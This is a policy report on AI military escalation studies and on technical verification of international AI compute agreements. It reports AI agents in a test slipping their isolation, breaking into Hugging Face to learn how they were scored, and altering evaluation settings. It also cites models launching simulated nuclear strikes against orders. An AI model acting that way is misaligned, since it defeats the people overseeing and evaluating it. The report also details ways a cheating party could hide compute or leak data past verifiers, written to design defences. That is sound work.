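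The goals given to AI players may strongly affect whether they escalate a conflict. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a list, so they cannot tell which difference between the two studies mattered. Other researchers attribute escalation to training texts that contain a lot about deterrence and little about de-escalation.

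Deadlines also made a large difference in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

The advice also changes with details that should not affect it, such as the language of the prompt. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear strike on an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English figure to 93%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language, though the game rewarded launching with guaranteed victory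 at no risk.

Models also give different answers when they get the same prompt again. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

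Simple changes can make a model less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day war game with a small model from the French company Mistral, ten times for each change. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. However, their de-escalation instruction was shorter than 50 words, and anyone who can add it can also delete it. The instruction may also not always work, since Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments from 2025 in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders.

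### Comparisons with people

A model that escalates is more worrying if a person in the same position would not. The recent experiments above had no human players, so the best comparison is from an earlier study. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams facing the same crisis.

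GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon select targets, but all three models were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. The simulated discussions were oddly harmonious, and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results.

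Earlier that year, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that all five models they tested escalated in unpredictable ways, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Their experiment did much to start this research. Companies have since replaced all the models in both studies, so the results are weak evidence about the systems a government would use now.

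### What a simulated game can show

A game can show that a model's advice depends on something that should not matter, such as the language of the question. A government can also use a game to compare two systems before buying one. But Payne's 95% does not estimate how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. People playing to win a game about nuclear war might use them often too, since they know nobody will die.

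The games also omit much of what happens in a real crisis, when leaders can call an ally, ask for more information or wait. Some models refuse to say whether to launch a nuclear strike when asked directly, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and software, and could behave differently from the public version of the same model.

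Rare behavior is especially hard to rule out. If a model never launches in 30 runs, its true launch rate could still be nearly 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a launch, and the result would apply only to the situations tested.

Bad advice from an AI does no harm if the leader ignores it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. This is encouraging, but an experiment cannot reproduce the pressure on a president during a missile alert.

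These results suggest a few restrictions short of a ban. Staff should write their own assessment before seeing the AI system's, and should never tell the system simply to win. They should also ask important questions several times, because a single answer can't show whether the system's advice varies. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of its answers, five separate answers have about a 67% chance of revealing that variation.

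### Cyberattacks that no state ordered

In an autonomous cyber operation, an AI system chooses its next steps, and perhaps its targets, without a person approving each one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI says that on July 19 five agents also ran commands on its own research computers and changed evaluation settings.

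OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The dispute went to court because the company, its victim and the state suing it were all in the United States. If the agents had broken into a Chinese government laboratory, officials in Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated attackers coming from a leading American AI company. Under the usual rules of state responsibility, a company's act counts as its government's only if the government directed, controlled or adopted it. China could hardly know whether the US government had done so in the first few hours, when it might already be planning a response. A quick notice from Washington could help, if China believed it.

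MAIM would make this confusion more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states improve their ability to disable rival AI projects with cyberattacks, so they never need to use missiles. A state that expects such attacks has more reason to treat a runaway test as a real attack.

An obvious restriction is to require a person to order every attack on a foreign network, and to keep autonomous systems away from nuclear command networks. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it exempts cyber capabilities. A rule for armed forces also would not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI was running a test. Companies that test AI hacking skills need to physically disconnect the test computers from the internet, and somebody outside the test team should be able to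 stop all the agents at once.

### Fully automated AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to deter fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". In their example, one AI system does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

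The example also shows why human review would fail. The copies would do the work of a million researchers. At one proposal per researcher per week, a company would need 20,000 human reviewers, each reading 50 proposals a week. The company would be tempted to let another AI system review the proposals, or to have one person approve them all unread.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully automated research from research in which AI assists people. Companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, and no single step turns that into full automation. Companies could therefore easily evade a ban on fully automated research by keeping a few people nominally in charge. A limit on what AI systems can do without a person's approval would be clearer. For example, a rule could cap the compute that AI systems may use for research on their own, and require people to test each new model before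 it helps design the next one.

A company that obeyed such a rule alone would fall behind. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI because each side would expect the other to continue in secret. They would instead use the threat of sabotage to enforce restraint, but that threat works only if a rival can tell who is complying.

### Who could check each restriction

| Restriction | Who could check it | What they could miss |
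|---|---|---|
| A person decides on any use of nuclear weapons | The state's own military and legislature; rivals can read only its published doctrine | How far that person relies on an AI system |
| Staff write their own assessment and ask an AI system several times | The leader's office, from records of the questions and answers | An official privately consulting a commercial chatbot |
| A person orders every cyberattack | Military commanders and company auditors; the victim's investigators, after an attack | Whether anyone gave the order, if the records are missing or false |
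| AI researchers stay within a compute limit | Government auditors at the company; a rival's inspectors, if they can record what the chips run | Approvals that nobody reads, and work spread over small sites |

Limits on software use are harder to verify than limits on large training runs, mainly because running software can take so little hardware. Satellites can detect a site large enough for frontier training, but the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example fits in the memory of just 25 H100 processors. A government could run an AI crisis adviser in a locked room without foreign satellites detecting it.

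The same model on the same chips can also do permitted or forbidden work. The difference may be a line of instructions, access to a network, or a setting that lets the model act without approval. An operator could make any of these changes within minutes of an inspector leaving, whereas removing 100,000 chips would take weeks.

Fujimoto and Benz compare this with nuclear arms control, which relies on physical measurement. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No equivalent measurement can show whether a model will escalate a conflict, and methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet reliable enough to settle an argument between experts.

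Some limits on software can be physical. If launching a missile requires two officers to turn keys, and no cable connects the AI system to the launch equipment, an inspector can verify both without understanding the model. A nuclear-armed state is unlikely to let a rival inspect its command network, but its own inspectors could.

A state gains from keeping AI away from its launch controls even if its rivals don't, because this protects it from its own accidents. It puts itself at a much greater disadvantage if it limits automated research and its rivals don't, so this is where states most need to check each other. Checking is also most likely to work here, because research on the scale that rivals fear needs many chips.

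## What to declare and how to find what was not declared

An inspection that could reassure a rival about a training run starts with a list of chips. The side that opens its data centers to inspection is the prover, and the side that checks its claims is the verifier. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be both prover and verifier. They could also have a third party do the checking, as many states let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material.

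The verifier has to check that the prover used its declared compute as stated and that it has no large amount of undeclared compute. Doing only one of these checks achieves little. For example, a state could run nine data centers exactly as declared and do the forbidden work at a tenth data center that it left off the list.

### A sample declaration

A declaration needs more than a power figure, because sites differ in how much computing capacity they get from each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s and that its computing hardware uses 237 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* estimates 151,000 H100s and 133 megawatts. By these estimates, Google's site uses about a third more power for the same computing capacity, so a verifier who knew only the megawatts could misjudge a site's capacity by tens of thousands of H100s.

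The table shows what an imaginary, somewhat smaller site might declare for the month of June.

| Item | Sample entry | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Site and owner | One campus of four buildings, with its coordinates, owner and operator | Low, since satellites can find a site this large, though the full list could help an enemy choose targets |
| Chips | 96,000 H100s in 12,000 servers, plus 960 spares, each with its serial number and rack | Medium, since serial numbers may expose suppliers or purchases that broke export controls |
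| Power | 144 megawatts for computing hardware at full load; a 180-megawatt grid connection | Low for the totals, higher for the substation and wiring plans |
| Network links | One cluster of 64,000 chips and four of 8,000; two outside links of 400 gigabits per second | Low for the capacity, high for the cable routes, which a saboteur could cut |
| Classes of workload | 69.1 million chip-hours: 46.1 million for training, 16 million for inference, 4 million for experiments, 3 million idle or under repair | Medium, since competitors could see how much the owner spends on research |
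| Training runs above 10²⁵ operations | One run on the large cluster, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations in June | High for the size and timing, which hint at the next model; extremely high for the code, data and weights |

A verifier can check some of the declared figures with simple arithmetic. June has 720 hours, so 96,000 chips provide 69.1 million chip-hours, and the hours declared for each workload class have to add up to that total. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs often reach around 40% of this. At that speed, 46.1 million chip-hours come to about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the declaration. If the owner had declared half as many operations, the verifier would ask what the large cluster did for the rest of the month.

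The threshold of 10²⁵ operations comes from the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

Declaring where chips are reveals much less than declaring what they do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the risk of attack. Weights and training code are different because a rival that obtained them could use them at once. The prover can keep these files and hand over a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that commits the prover to a file's exact content without revealing it.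 The workload classes should also leave out customers' names, which could reveal where essential services run.

### Four claims and six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues split the verifier's two jobs into four claims to check.

1. The declared work is what the prover says it is. The June training run really produced the model whose fingerprint the prover handed over.
2. The declared work follows the rules. An honest declaration can still describe a forbidden model.
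3. The declared chips did no other large job, for example during hours listed as idle.
4. The prover has no large group of chips outside the declaration.

A careful cheat will violate whichever claim the verifier is worst at checking. If the verifier would catch a violation of the first three claims 90% of the time but would find hidden sites only 30% of the time, its chance of catching the cheat is 30%, and better checks at declared sites would not raise it.

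The framework has six "layers". Each is a set of similar tools that could, if fully developed, cover all four claims without the others.

1. Security features in the AI chips. The chip starts only with approved software, which signs a record of the code and data it runs. No other layer sees as much, but these features have a poor security record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. If the chips turned out to be insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
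2. Network taps, which are devices that copy traffic between chips so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. They can be added to existing data centers, but the fastest links run through equipment that manufacturers would have to redesign.
3. Analog sensors, such as power meters. The verifier estimates how much the chips did and compares this with the declared work, some of which it runs again on its own computers. The estimates have wide margins of error.
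4. Whistleblower programs. Employees see part of their employer's declaration in confidence, meet the verifier regularly and can report a lie, perhaps for a reward.
5. Interviews. The verifier asks staff a narrow set of agreed questions and looks for contradictions.
6. National intelligence. Spies, intercepted messages and hacking can work without the prover's consent, but other countries may find the evidence hard to check.

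The last three layers depend on how many people know. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Neither list includes most of the people who build and maintain data centers. If each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95% with 300 people, but only 18% with 20. A government would choose those 20 carefully, and automation is reducing the number of engineers a project needs.

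The layers also protect each other. A state would need engineers to tamper with its chips, and one of them might report it. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to counter every trick they considered, but they expect that cheaters could get around the chip features and external devices until researchers solve many technical problems.

### What works now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit each declared data center, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Inspectors could begin counting almost immediately, because this requires access to the building but hardly any new technology. Most of the other methods in the survey need years of research first. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a secure processor installed beside each AI chip, which engineers could probably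 design and test in under two years and then add to existing machines.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the same month as the six-layer framework, reaches a similar view. According to the report, states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. External devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and owners would have to replace the old ones. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop these features and another four years before enough chips have them.

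The reports differ most about how much to rely on people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three separate layers of verification, but say it is unclear how reliable these are. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone. That caution seems right for a secret government project with hand-picked staff, but a company with thousands of employees would find it much harder to keep a secret.

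A trusted execution environment, a technology already on sale, is a protected part of a processor that runs an approved program on data the machine's owner cannot read. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a trial in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used this kind of protection to run tests without showing each other their private data. He thinks it is good enough to start checking commercial models, but is not confident it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A system secure enough for state secrets would still need a few more years of work, much as the Oxford report had said nine months earlier.

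### Looking for hidden sites

A verifier can begin its search without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists satellite images, permits, news reports and company documents as sources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that massive chillers make large sites hard to hide. At Eagle Mountain, blurred fan blades and parked cars showed that two buildings were running. The satellite company SatVu told Payload that its heat images, in which each pixel covers 3.5 meters, show when a data center turns on its cooling.

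*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before each detection method fails. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers on a building of only about 2,000 square meters, which is unusual enough to notice. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, though four is a very small sample.

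Electricity records fail in much the same range. Data centers, unlike offices, use nearly the same power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and cold stores. There may be only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts in the world, so investigators could look at each one. But a site with 100 chips draws about as much power as an ordinary business, and there are millions of those. An owner with private generators might not appear in a utility's records.

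| Method | Size below which it fails | What else defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, including heat | About 10,000 H100s | Burying the site or disguising it as a factory |
| Aircraft and drones | About the same, though closer pictures settle some doubtful cases | A government that closes its airspace |
| Electricity records | Weak below 10,000 H100s, useless at about 100 | Private generators, or a utility that won't cooperate |
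| Chip sales records | No fixed size, but roughly a million chips may have no known owner | Smuggling and front companies |
| Location checks on chips | No lower limit for chips that support them | Stolen keys, older chips and chips kept offline |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | No fixed size; weak if only a few dozen people know | Careful vetting and surveillance of staff |

The sizes given for detecting sites through satellites and electricity records assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

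An underwater data center might escape satellite detection once it is running. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied an underwater site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, using 150 to 200 megawatts. At a depth of 35 meters, even a gentle current would spread the heat enough that the surface warmed by less than its natural variation. A floating microphone would have to come within about 5 to 20 kilometers to detect the site, which usually means entering the host country's territorial waters.

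Building and repairing the site would be much harder to conceal. It would need 75 to 100 sealed capsules and a heavy power cable that perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Large training runs also break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have a fault about every half hour, and repairs would be much harder on the seabed than on land. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would do better to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

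### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for buildings. A chip keeps its identity wherever its owner moves it, and very few companies can make the best ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and installation. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors then check random samples until the chips are destroyed, which would make it risky to move a large batch to a secret site.

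Random checks are much more likely to catch large diversions than small ones. If the owner of the sample site had secretly moved 960 of its 96,000 chips, or 1%, inspectors who looked for 300 random serial numbers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner had moved only 96, the chance would be 26%. The inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody had put a copied serial number on another chip.

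The main gap is chips that owners have already bought. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million, enough for ten sites with 100,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in, and Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of the chips.

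It can also be unclear who is using a known site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that deals to rent compute are sometimes secret, and that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Declarations should therefore cover tenants as well as owners.

A chip could also help prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Because light takes time to travel through optical fiber, a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds must come from less than 400 kilometers away. Replies to several servers can narrow down the chip's location. A chip on another continent cannot appear to be nearby, because its owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light.

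The check depends on the key staying secret, because a cheat who extracted it could leave a small computer at the declared address to sign the replies while the AI chip worked elsewhere. The check also cannot distinguish a declared data center from a secret one in the next town, so inspectors would still have to visit.

### Why a power meter is not enough

Power meters are attractive because a verifier can install its own and doesn't need to trust the prover's chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much computation a cheating prover could hide from a power meter. Baker also led the 2025 framework, in which such sensors are one of six layers.

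The imagined verifier has two large advantages, a perfect energy meter and the knowledge that the declared work really ran. The prover controls everything else, including the data, the chips' speed, the number format and how much power the chips use when idle. The verifier has to decide whether the energy total could include undeclared work.

The trouble is that the energy used per operation varies. On the Nvidia A100 chips in the study, the same 16-bit arithmetic took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, mostly depending on the numbers involved. Multiplying zeros takes less energy because fewer circuits have to switch. Hidden 8-bit arithmetic could use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

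Suppose the prover declares 100 operations and the meter reads 200 units of energy. The prover may have done the 100 operations at 2 units each, as an honest user might. Or it may have done them at 1 unit each and used the other 100 units for 200 hidden operations at half a unit each. The meter reads 200 in both cases, so a more accurate meter would not help tell them apart.

The largest amount of hidden work that the energy total allows is

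[(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) × *D* + *S*] ÷ *h*,

where *D* is the declared work, *r*<sub>high</sub> and *r*<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy it could take per operation, *S* is the uncertainty about idle power and other overhead, and *h* is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

The worst case is when declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. The energy total then leaves room for hidden work equal to 116% of capacity, because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast and 58% of the time is free. Real training runs often use around 40% of capacity, close to this worst case.

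The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that a real cheat may not be able to reach. Kimpson and colleagues also carried out an actual deception, hiding work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using no more energy than an honest run. More information lowers the limit, as the table shows. Each row adds information to the row above.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
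|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at the same chip speed | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work is one of two tested kinds of language-model computation | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and loaded with data throughout | 0.059 |

The second row already requires the verifier to observe the chip's speed independently, which no verifier can do today. Without that, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 1. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about what the cheat wants to run. Even if all these conditions held at the sample site, 5.9% of its theoretical capacity for June would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a secret training run above the EU threshold.

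Power readings could be less certain for a whole data center. The study measured single chips with their built-in energy counters, while an outside meter would also pick up cooling and power conversion, which add uncertainty. Newer chips may also give different numbers. Power readings can still show that a supposedly closed site is running, or that a site uses far more electricity than its declared chips could. To limit hidden work at a busy site, a verifier would have to combine these readings with network taps and recomputation.

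### Smaller runs, scattered chips and better algorithms

A rule that covers only very large training runs may miss the models that rivals fear. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed treaties that would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. A limit of 10²⁶ would have missed those models, so a declaration should account for all of a site's chip-hours, not just its biggest runs.

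A developer could also divide one run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might train a model together. Twenty such groups would have 100,000 chips, but each group would use well under 10 megawatts, too little for satellites to pick out reliably. They suggest limiting how fast data can enter and leave small groups of chips, because training across sites normally needs a lot of bandwidth, while answering users' questions in text needs little. But researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, so the limit might have to tighten over time.

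Chip tracking works better when sites are scattered, because 5,000 missing chips would show up in a count whether they were at one site or many. But it would not cover gaming processors, the best of which are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips.

Better algorithms are the hardest problem, because they reduce the number of chips a cheat needs. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a forbidden model takes 100,000 H100s three months to train today, then at that rate a cheat could train an equally capable model in the same time with 10,000 chips after 15 months, 1,000 after about two and a half years and 100 in less than four. Progress may slow, and some improvements might help only large runs. But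 even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, in just over two years the number of chips needed would fall below what satellites can reliably detect.

By then the leading developers would probably have moved on to much stronger models, and rivals might fear the old one less. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced work and gain time to prepare defenses before others can copy it.

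Ansari cites an estimate that the new chip features would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. By then, a cheater might need only a handful of chips. Counting chips can start much sooner, and each month of delay makes it harder, because inspectors will have to trace every chip that leaves the factory unrecorded.

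## Recording what a data center computes without reading it

Counting chips shows where they are, and a power meter shows roughly how hard they are working, but neither shows what they compute. A verifier could find out by reading everything that enters and leaves the data center, but that includes customers' private messages and sometimes model weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording this traffic in a form that the verifier cannot read, then checking a small sample of it in a sealed facility. That paper covers the recording equipment, and *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for MIRI, describes the rest of the system.

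### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarize a contract. The chatbot runs in a data center whose only links to the outside are a few optical cables. Each cable passes through a secure gateway, which contains a network tap.

1. The request arrives, and the data center removes the encryption that protected it on the internet.
2. The gateway copies the contents and computes a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. It handles the request as part of a continuous stream and does not know what the data means.
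3. The chips write the summary, which leaves through the gateway. The gateway hashes it too.
4. The gateway sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier. The prover gets an identical copy.
5. The prover stores the request, the summary and the settings that the chips used, with an index that links each hash to the stored data.
6. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including one that covers this summary.
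7. The prover copies the matching records into a rerun facility, a small group of guarded computers in the same data center. These computers confirm that the records produce the hash, run the declared model again and compare the results.
8. If everything matches, the facility reports only that the hash passed. The verifier never sees the contract.

One hash can cover parts of several answers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets of data, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the prover has to produce both answers. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work to rerun. If a single hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would take a month of computing.

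### How a hash commits the prover

A hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba. The code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work backward from a code to an unknown file, or to find two files with the same code.

Suppose the prover runs a forbidden model on June 3, and the verifier asks for the record in July. The prover can't substitute a false record, because its hash would differ from the one the verifier has held since June. The prover can only hand over the real record, which would expose the model, or hand over nothing, which would fail the check.

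Very short messages need extra protection, because the verifier could guess them. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could guess a likely sequence of up to about seven tokens in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing packets in groups of 100.

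### Why neither side has to trust the other's processors

Either side could tamper with a processor before installing it in the gateway. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. For three decades, arms control researchers have tried to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

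The gateway avoids this problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment. An optical splitter is a piece of fused glass fiber that sends the same light down two paths. It contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the processor sends. The prover computes the same hashes from its own records, so it would notice if the processor sent part of a customer's message instead of a hash.

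The processor could still hide information in the timing or brightness of its signals. To prevent this, a device supplied by the prover receives each hash and resends it on its own schedule. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the hash has not changed.

Customer traffic needs similar cleaning, because each message carries technical numbers that the sender can choose. A sender can hide one bit in each message by choosing between two values, which adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 messages a second. The gateway replaces these numbers with random ones. The two sides generate the random numbers together, because either side could hide a message in numbers it chose alone.

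1. Each side picks a long random number and sends the other side its hash.
2. When both hashes have arrived, the two sides reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
3. They combine the numbers digit by digit. In binary, two equal digits give 0 and two different digits give 1, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly.

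### The rerun facility

The rerun facility handles customers' data and model weights in readable form, so it needs stricter protection than the gateway. Cankaya proposes at least three small computer clusters that use different hardware and software from separate suppliers. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts another. All the clusters receive the same records, and the facility releases a verdict only if their results match.

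A single tampered cluster therefore can't issue a false verdict or attach a stolen secret to a true verdict. It could still leak information one bit at a time by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the two sides would need to limit how many disagreements they tolerate.

AI chips are so complex that even a government that buys them may not trust them. Each party can still use them for the heavy calculation, then use a much simpler computer to compare the result with the answer that the prover claims to have given. The AI chips receive the customer's request but not the claimed answer, so a tampered chip can't copy it.

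Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, may eventually replace the facility. One proof for a model with 13 billion weights took about 803 seconds on a single AI chip, so 28 chips could produce 3,000 proofs a day. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips. These proofs do not yet reproduce the exact rounding that AI chips use.

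### How many records to check

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The same arithmetic applies to the random checks of chip serial numbers. If 1% of the records are false, the chance that 300 checks find no false record is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%.

| Records checked | Chance of catching 1% false records | Chance of catching 0.1% false records |
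|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records. Cankaya estimates that 200,000 chips would answer about 17 billion requests a day. Checking 3,000 of those requests, or one in 5.7 million, would give a verifier a 95% chance of catching a cheat who falsified 0.1% of the records. A verifier who could make only 300 checks a day would have the same chance after ten days if the cheat kept falsifying records at that rate.

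Sampling is much worse at catching rare violations. If officials sent 100 forbidden requests in a day, 3,000 checks would have about a one in 57,000 chance of finding any of them. The method therefore suits a limit on large-scale automated AI research, but it could not enforce a rule about the advice a leader gets from an AI system in a crisis.

### When a rerun gives a slightly different answer

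The sampling arithmetic holds only if inspectors can tell a false record from a true one by rerunning the computation. This is difficult because AI chips round their results and do not always add numbers in the same order, so an identical rerun can give a slightly different result. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds their sum to 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. In a language model, such a difference can occasionally change the next word it produces.

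A verifier who insisted on identical answers would therefore accuse honest provers. But if the verifier tolerates small differences, a dishonest prover can hide messages in them. For example, where "big" and "large" are almost equally likely, the prover could use "big" for 0 and "large" for 1.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheating prover could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden data would total 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the chips spend all their time answering requests and that the prover controls every answer. Even so, this channel is by far the largest known leak in the design.

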